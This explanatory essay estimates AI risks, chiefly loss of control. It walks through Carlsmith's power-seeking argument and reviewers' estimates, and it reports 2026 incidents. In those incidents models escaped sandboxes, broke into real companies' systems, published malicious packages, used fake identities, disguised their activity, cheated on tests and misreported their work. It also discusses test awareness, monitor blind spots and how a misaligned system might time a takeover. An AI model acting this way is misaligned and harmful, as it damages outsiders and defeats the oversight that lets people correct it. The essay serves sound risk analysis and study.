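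No one yet knows whether young people as a group are worse off. A would-be analyst who becomes a dental assistant may earn less for years, or she may be happier and better paid at 30. Payroll records don't show which jobs people wanted, and none of these studies followed the people employers turned away.

This uncertainty affects how severe the harm could be. Suppose AI caused a quarter of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, the same share as in Denmark's exposed industries, and each person affected now earns $15,000 a year less in another job. The loss would be about $5.6 billion a year. If AI caused all of it and everyone affected were out of work instead of earning $70,000 a year, the loss would be $105 billion a year, enough to count as catastrophic in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Low unemployment makes the second case very unlikely, but the evidence is consistent with a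 wide range of losses between zero and $105 billion.

Most of these records also end in or before the summer of 2026, so they show how employers responded to the AI systems of 2023 to early 2026. Firms have had only weeks to reorganise around models like Claude Fable 5.2, which can complete far more freelance projects than the best agents of a year earlier.

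## A six-step estimate of the risk that AI takes power

Payroll records can show whether firms are hiring fewer graduates, but a large-scale loss of control over AI has never happened, so estimates of its probability rest on arguments about what advanced AI systems would do and whether people could stop them. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made one of the most explicit estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

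The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could do if they gained power over people.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
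| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
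| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result is therefore about 5%. The fourth row also helps rank harms, because $1 trillion is ten times the financial threshold for a catastrophic outcome in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. On Carlsmith's figures, misaligned AI is almost three times as likely to cause damage on the scale of $1 trillion as to cause an existential catastrophe.

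He warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%. He has since joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

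Only part of the 5% concerns a sudden takeover. Carlsmith also includes futures in which many AI systems gain power over years, partly by peaceful means such as selling useful goods and services. His estimate for a takeover within hours or months would have to be lower.

### Which premises AI progress has settled

Carlsmith wrote when GPT-3 was among the best language models, and he saw a 35% chance that nobody could build the systems he described within half a century. By late 2026 the first premise is largely settled. Current models carry out long plans, and any of them can explain why an AI system that people switch off cannot finish its task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites a finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the testers could measure. The second premise is settled too, since the leading AI companies compete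 to sell such agents and use them in their own research.

If both premises are certain and Carlsmith's other answers stay the same, the product rises from 5% to 10%. He might now answer the other four differently, because the systems arrived decades before 2070. People have had less time to learn how to make them safe, and more years remain in which something could go wrong.

The third premise remains open, and tests of current models are more relevant to it than to the others. The fourth and fifth are still forecasts, because no AI system has caused close to $1 trillion in damage by seeking power. The sixth is partly a moral judgement, so someone who thinks AI systems might create a good future without us could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth.

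### Why the loss could be sudden

Christiano's influence-seeking systems would behave well for as long as that served their goals. Any AI system whose long-term goal conflicts with what people want has the same reason to behave well at first, perhaps for years after release, because resistance will probably fail while people can still retrain it or switch it off.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could turn gradual progress into a sudden event. Suppose taking control would fully achieve such a system's goal, continued cooperation would achieve a fifth of it, and a failed attempt would achieve none of it. The system then gains from an attempt only when the chance of success is above 20%. If that chance starts at zero and rises by two percentage points a month, people would notice nothing unusual for ten months, and the system would have reason to act in the eleventh.

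With these numbers, however, nearly four out of five first attempts would fail, and people might then have time to respond. A system that gets more from cooperation would wait longer. If cooperation were worth 90, the system would wait until the chance of success passed 90%. Giving AI systems more of what they want could therefore make attempts rarer but more likely to succeed.

Carlsmith expects some failed attempts to gain power before a catastrophe, but thinks people might see them only for a short time. A system that understands why power is useful may soon also understand how to avoid getting caught. Developers who correct the failures they see may wrongly conclude that they have solved the problem, when more capable systems have only become better at predicting what people will detect.

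People would also get no second attempt after a successful takeover. Engineers can clean up after a reactor accident and learn from it, but an AI system that had taken power would try to stop people from undoing the damage. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies this danger, sees the move from training to the real world as a critical change in conditions. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith objects that there may be no single moment of release. Developers can try a system in limited settings, learn from what goes wrong and withdraw it. This works well for unintentional mistakes, but less well if the system behaves differently once it has more power.

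The two men also disagree about whether people would act on a warning. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares points out that COVID-19 cost about $10 trillion and still did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith answers that much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl greatly reduced the use of nuclear power. Soares accepts that a failed AI attack that killed 50 million people might change minds, but he expects few failures of that size because he thinks an AI system capable of so much damage could probably kill everyone.

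A much smaller warning came in 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked systems belonging to the startup Hugging Face. That September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, while President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". The pause shows that a company will sometimes slow its own work after a warning, but it is weak evidence that every company would stop at once if safety required it.

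### AI systems that do AI research

AI capabilities could rise quickly if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. People would then have less time between a first warning and a system they could not stop. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

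Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "led" work when it completed most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. This is the second-highest level on the six-level scale that Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such measurements, and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of work done by AI.

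If AI does a share *f* of the research work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. A rise to 26% would therefore make research 1.35 times as fast, while 90% would make it 10 times as fast and 99% would make it 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come when people had almost nothing left to do, which is a reason to expect a late and sudden jump.

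Other limits could prevent that jump. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, automating everything else would at most double their speed. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats automated AI research as a possible source of major strategic surprise but finds that experts disagree about how likely the extreme scenarios are.

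Outsiders would also have trouble seeing the jump begin. CSET notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, attempted an outside check in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret much of that evidence.

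People already review only a tiny part of what these systems do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers. This much human review may be enough if the automated monitors are reliable. But if they share the flaws of the agents they check, people could miss a problem that builds up from one model to the next. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic describes such a future, in which AI improves itself and rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

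### What the reviewers estimated

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The twelve published reviews range from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by Soares, with a median of about 3%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave similar estimates in his Alignment Newsletter, first 3% and later 4%.

The reviewers had different reasons for their low estimates, and AI progress has weakened some of those reasons more than others. The last column below shows the product of each person's original answers to the other premises, assuming the first two are certain.

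| Reviewer | Original estimate, to 2070 | With premises 1 and 2 certain |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 30% | 51% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 5% | 10% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 2% | 21% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, AI researcher | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Wallace gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070. He was less worried than Carlsmith only because he expected slower progress, and his other answers now imply twice Carlsmith's figure. He gave no figure for the sixth premise, so the table uses 100%. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also expected slow progress, but had other reasons for optimism. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems worked together to deceive people for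 a long time. Garfinkel thought it might be easy to train systems not to seek power.

In 2023 a group of superforecasters answered the same questions and gave a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but gave a 25% chance of damage above $1 trillion, compared with his 65%. If such damage occurred, they saw a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment, compared with his 40%. They disagreed with him mainly about whether people would contain dangerous AI.

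Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because he gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power because power helps with nearly any goal. He accepts that power would be useful to them, but not that they would pursue it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems to want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would permanently disempower humanity.

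He also thinks that known cases of AI learning the wrong goal are too mild to support this. One program trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests, but it was a very simple system. In a standard thought experiment, a superintelligence gives everyone tumours so that it can find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

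This shows that a common argument for power-seeking has a gap. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence, because a model can know the right answer and still act differently when it has a task to finish. A power-seeking system would also have reason to give the reassuring answer, as Thorstad acknowledges in discussing why misaligned goals are hard to detect. The gap justifies doubt, but Thorstad would need strong positive evidence of safety to justify a figure as low as 0.1%. Carlsmith, at 40%, already considers the premise more likely to be false than true.

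### Does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

Soares objects to the method as well as the numbers. People like to appear reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, while three multiply to 12.5%. Someone could therefore lower the estimate just by dividing the same story into more steps.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes full account of the earlier steps, but people find this hard when one hidden cause affects several steps. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Each step then has an average probability of 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But the true probability of all three steps is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%.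 A forecaster who saw the first step happen should conclude that the world is probably careless and raise the probability of the second from 50% to 82%.

Carlsmith warned of this problem in his report, but he replies to Soares that some claims really do require many things to happen, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack. He also sees little reason for the technical difficulty of making AI safe to depend on when it arrives or how well governments respond. His three-step version also gives about 5%, but he adjusted its figures to match the longer version, so it is not an independent check.

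The reviewers' answers suggest that the effect Soares describes is real. Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the overall risk. Part of that gap could arise because the product of a group's median answers need not equal its median overall estimate. The six answers from Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Soares's own estimate fell from 77% with three steps to 69% with six. All three gaps are in the direction he predicts, but the effect is far too small to explain why estimates differ by a factor of millions.

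Soares adds that survival may require several things to go right. For example, if it requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that people might survive without all three, since a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. Disaster could also happen without all of Carlsmith's premises being true, for example if someone released a dangerous system by accident or built one out of curiosity. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for such cases.

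### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for near-certainty

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book as saying that AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that if they succeed, life on Earth would end.

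Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers make AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, rather than by writing its goals line by line. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will make it pursue goals, which may not be the ones its developers wanted. Evolution, for example, shaped humans to like energy-rich food, and humans then invented sweeteners with no calories. In their view, a superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and it would be able to take them. Nobody could learn from a first failure, because it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

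The claim is conditional, so it doesn't by itself make catastrophe probable by a particular date. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and would then be 95% likely to kill everyone, the risk by 2030 is 19%. A conditional probability as high as 95% also requires every step towards catastrophe to be very likely. Suppose catastrophe requires that a superintelligence has goals of its own, that these conflict with human survival, that it can defeat all opposition, and that nobody corrects it in time. If each step is 90% likely, the probability of catastrophe is 66%. For that probability to reach 95%, each step must be almost 99% likely.

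Critics mostly object that the book does not justify such confidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book relies on thought experiments and builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds that some examples don't make sense and that the book leaves premises unexplained. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also fault the book for its lack of evidence, though they run an AI company and have a commercial interest in the question. Critics can't fairly demand direct evidence of a takeover before a superintelligence exists, but they can ask for evidence that training produces dangerous goals and that developers cannot detect or remove them.

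In reply to Soares, Carlsmith does not think evolution is a strong guide to how difficult alignment will be, because nobody was trying to prevent humans from developing new goals as they evolved, whereas AI developers can look for bad goals and try to remove them. He also doubts that dangerous abilities must appear all at once. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and engineers needed years to build one that could cross the Atlantic. Soares thinks intelligence may be different, because a plan that is 90% complete can be useless until the last 10% is added.

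The danger remains serious despite these replies, because developers do not fully understand how their models work and may have little time to learn. But several steps in the book's argument depend on unsettled questions about training and the speed of progress, so the argument supports a substantial risk better than near-certainty.

### When this would be the most probable harm

Sudden loss of control could be the worst of the three harms even if its probability is 5%. But it almost certainly isn't the most probable if we count any noticeable harm, because chatbots already mislead some users and young people already find fewer office jobs.

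Job loss could well cause $1 trillion in damage too. If each displaced worker loses $84,000, the 1.4 years' pay calculated earlier, about 12 million job losses would be enough. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 14% for misaligned AI, and considers it the more likely cause of this much damage before 2070, would have to put the chance of such job losses below 14%.

Sudden loss of control is a stronger candidate for the most probable harm if we count only irreversible outcomes, where the main alternative is gradual disempowerment. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, and sudden events account for half of that. A sudden takeover, at 5%, is then more probable than gradual disempowerment only if gradual disempowerment has less than a 5.6% chance in the 90% of futures without a takeover. That would be true if gradual disempowerment is unlikely, as Davidson believes, but not if it is the baseline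 scenario, as Mowshowitz believes.

The order also depends on what an AI system needs to take power. Companies may take years to reorganise around AI, but a takeover could begin inside one company that has not yet released the model. Soares thinks that a sufficiently intelligent system could complete the takeover with an internet connection, by obtaining money anonymously and hiring people for physical tasks. If he is right, sudden loss of control could come before most companies have reorganised. Carlsmith notes that automated factories, weapons and power grids would be much easier for AI to control than those that need human workers. If a takeover requires such automation, mass job loss would probably come first, because the machines that AI could seize would already have replaced many workers.

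## What safety tests of frontier models found in 2026

Tests of current models are most relevant to Carlsmith's third premise, that AI systems which might seek power are much easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive to use. In 2026, several developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence on a milder version of this problem, in which a model exceeds its authority in order to finish an assigned task. Some of that evidence comes from tests that accidentally reached real people.

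### Tests that reached real systems

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist quoted in CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, said the easiest way to pass the test was to take the answers from Hugging Face.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, they did.

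In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that the model had also deleted records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

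AISI had a similar incident later that month. It had deliberately given models internet access for a cybersecurity exercise and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

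The behaviour was far more common in AISI's exercise than in the runs Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic's first review found it in six runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, it occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure shows how often it would occur in ordinary use. Most of Anthropic's runs may never have given the model an opportunity to behave this way, while AISI's exercise was very hard, and an error in some prompts made it look impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI notes that the behaviour also occurred in runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

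Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports another incident at OpenAI, in which a research model designed to work offline got online during training on 20 September and used a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

The known damage from all these incidents is small. It is far below the $1.4 billion that separates a "deviation" from a bounded loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, so the incidents count as deviations.

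### Why the models carried on

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

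Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack in AISI's incident. They took the model's summary of its progress from just before it submitted the malicious code, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such facts in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25.

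When the model was asked directly about the situation and given about four more facts, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they gave the same answer. This further weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o's sensible moral answers.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its bad arguments all led to the conclusion that he was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favours convenient conclusions, but they don't know enough about the training to confirm it. Anthropic examined its training data and found no single cause.

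The models acquired accounts and stolen credentials, which are small forms of power, because they were useful. This is the mechanism behind the theory of power-seeking, and it occurred despite the models' safety training. But the theory also depends on models having goals that outlast the task, and Anthropic found no sign of any. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer quoted by CBS News, calls the pattern "genie behavior", in which an AI model grants a wish by unexpected and sometimes harmful means.

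Anthropic also found no attempt to hide evidence or to work with other agents. In AISI's incident, however, one agent disguised its earlier activity and left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Similar behaviour led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

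Part of the problem came from making the model more persistent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. As Mint describes it, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that was less likely to do something unauthorised. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when its first approach fails, but an agent that never gives up will eventually try something it shouldn't. If the same training produces both persistence and unauthorised actions, safe systems will be harder to build than useful ones, as Carlsmith's premise requires.

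The decision is evidence against the other half of the premise, because it shows a company can find a misaligned model too unattractive to sell. OpenAI had taken a more drastic step in August, when it paused its largest planned training run of one type to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

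A release standard works only if the tests detect the problem. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June and acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Even when a developer withholds a model, this protects only the public, because the developer can still use it internally.

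### Why Anthropic rates the risk as low

Anthropic's next models did much better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from everything outside it. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping it.

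Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios (about 56), compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The rate in ordinary work should be lower because most real tasks have a legitimate solution, but Anthropic's earlier incidents happened in the kind of situation these scenarios imitate.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. According to ITmedia's Japanese report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, it did so after Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of test environments. In one experiment, where several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

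Anthropic bases its rating for Mythos 5.2 on the sandbox result as well as monitoring during training, reviews of how the model behaves inside the company, outside testing, and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal computations. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that the company updates a standing argument of numbered claims and records what each new model changes. Mythos 5.2 is better at acting covertly, and its greater capabilities weaken two of the other claims. Anthropic still thinks the remaining evidence is more than enough to support its conclusion.

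Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating but worries about the method. If each model weakens the argument only slightly, the company may approve every step and end up relying on an argument it would reject if it started afresh.

A lower rate of misbehaviour also doesn't guarantee a lower risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called an earlier model, Mythos Preview, its best-aligned so far and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous mountains. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a factor of almost 13, so the expected damage would be as high as before if companies put the newer model in 13 times as many tempting situations, or if each violation did 13 times as much damage.

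### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

AISI's results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 further complicate this good news. AISI's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Mythos 5 had raised that possibility in only 2% of runs in an earlier set of AISI tests.

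A good score on a safety test is reassuring because we expect the model to behave the same way when nobody is testing it. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, the score measures only how it behaves when it has that suspicion. A misaligned system would have a reason to behave well for a time, but a model can change its behavior during a test without any long-term plan, much as many drivers with no criminal intentions slow down when they see a speed camera.

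Test awareness could account for the whole improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and leaves 39% of the time when it doesn't, the same rate as Mythos 5. It would then score 3.1% if it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios, and AISI found that it suspected one in 96%.

Other results make such an extreme explanation unlikely. The table compares the sandbox results with two further measures. The first is how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider, which Järviniemi and colleagues counted in AISI's earlier tests on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The second, in the last column, is the share of transcripts in which the model's internal computations indicated that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from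 Anthropic's behavioural audits.

| Model | Went outside the weakened sandbox | Tried to attack an outsider in AISI's simulations | Test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 60% | no figure |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 0.3% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | no figure | 43% |

Test awareness affected Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost equally often in the audits, but Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox more than six times as often. Something other than awareness probably explains the difference, and the obvious candidate is that Opus 5.5 is better aligned. This assumes that awareness in the audits is a fair guide to awareness in the sandbox, but Opus 5.5 might have shown more test awareness there.

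An outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), tested the effect of models' awareness of being tested more directly. It gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%. It hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it.

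These figures support both explanations. Without the line, the newer model cheated less than the older one, which suggests better alignment, unless it had already guessed that it was in a test. With the line, its cheating fell by another 27 percentage points, which only test awareness can explain. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

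Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks the people in an exercise are fictional may attack them because it expects nobody to get hurt. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to attack an outsider in 32% of runs, up from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. But in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly described the results it was seeing as fabricated in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person.

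Measured rates of harmful behavior depend as much on the test's design as on the model. In Anthropic's own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's simulations, the same two newer models tried to attack an outsider in 1% and 0.3% of runs. Both tests show a large improvement, but their rates for the newer models differ by a factor of 30 or more.

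Developers could narrow this uncertainty by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes that a situation is real. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of tests without estimating how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes its behaviour. Evidence from actual use would also help. OpenAI has reported that a model expressed awareness of a simulation in only 0.76% of internal traffic. If models are that rarely suspicious in real work, little of their good behaviour there will depend on suspicion.

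### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Developers can't train a model on a real opportunity to take power, so they have to use safer examples and hope that good behaviour carries over. Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), found that this sometimes works surprisingly well. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

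Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. It improved the models' scores on the test but not their behaviour in separate audits. A developer that responds to each incident by training on similar cases could therefore remove the warning signs without fixing the cause.

The fictional dilemmas were also much easier to recognise as moral questions than decisions made during a long technical task. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over to direct questions, which the model answered correctly, but less well to long and difficult tasks. Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

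Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a test excluded from the training. This suggests that broad training can help with unfamiliar cases, though a new test of the same weakness resembles the training much more than a chance to seize a power grid would.

### How the failures could combine

In the incidents of 2026, models did many of the things a loss of control would involve. They acted outside their authority, deceived people, acquired access, and in one case left help for other agents. To cause a catastrophe, a model would also need an opportunity to do enormous damage, the skill to succeed and a way to keep people from stopping it. The tests mostly measure how often a model misbehaves when researchers give it a strong temptation, and they do not measure how often such temptations arise in real work where the stakes are high.

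As with Carlsmith's premises, multiplying the known failure rates understates the risk if the failures share a cause. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 3% of tempting situations and a monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action goes unnoticed in 0.03% of those situations. But if the reasoning that led the model to act also causes the monitor to miss half of these actions, the figure is 1.5%, 50 times as high.

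Anthropic found a failure of this kind when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Asking models what they did is not a good substitute for monitoring them. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests in which all five models cheated and, when asked, admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

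Other safeguards did not depend on what the models wrote. The registry's automatic security system removed the malicious package, and AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour when the company tested them. Among AISI's five models, cheating did not tend to increase with capability, which suggests that training affects cheating more than capability does.

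These results make a damaging but containable incident much easier to imagine than in 2025. They are much weaker evidence about a permanent takeover, because no model in these incidents pursued a lasting goal or resisted a determined effort to stop it. However, people did not always notice when a model needed to be stopped. Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task. The company discovered the incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

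## Which observations would favour one picture over another

After discovering that incident, Anthropic found nothing else as serious in 481 million transcripts. How reassuring this is depends on whether the search would have caught another incident if there had been one. Bayes's rule, a basic result of probability theory, turns that judgement into arithmetic:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

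The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Suppose the odds that another serious incident existed were 1 to 1 before the search. If the search would miss one such incident in ten, finding nothing is a tenth as probable when there is an incident as when there isn't, so the odds fall to 1 to 10. If it would miss nine in ten, the odds fall only to 9 to 10.

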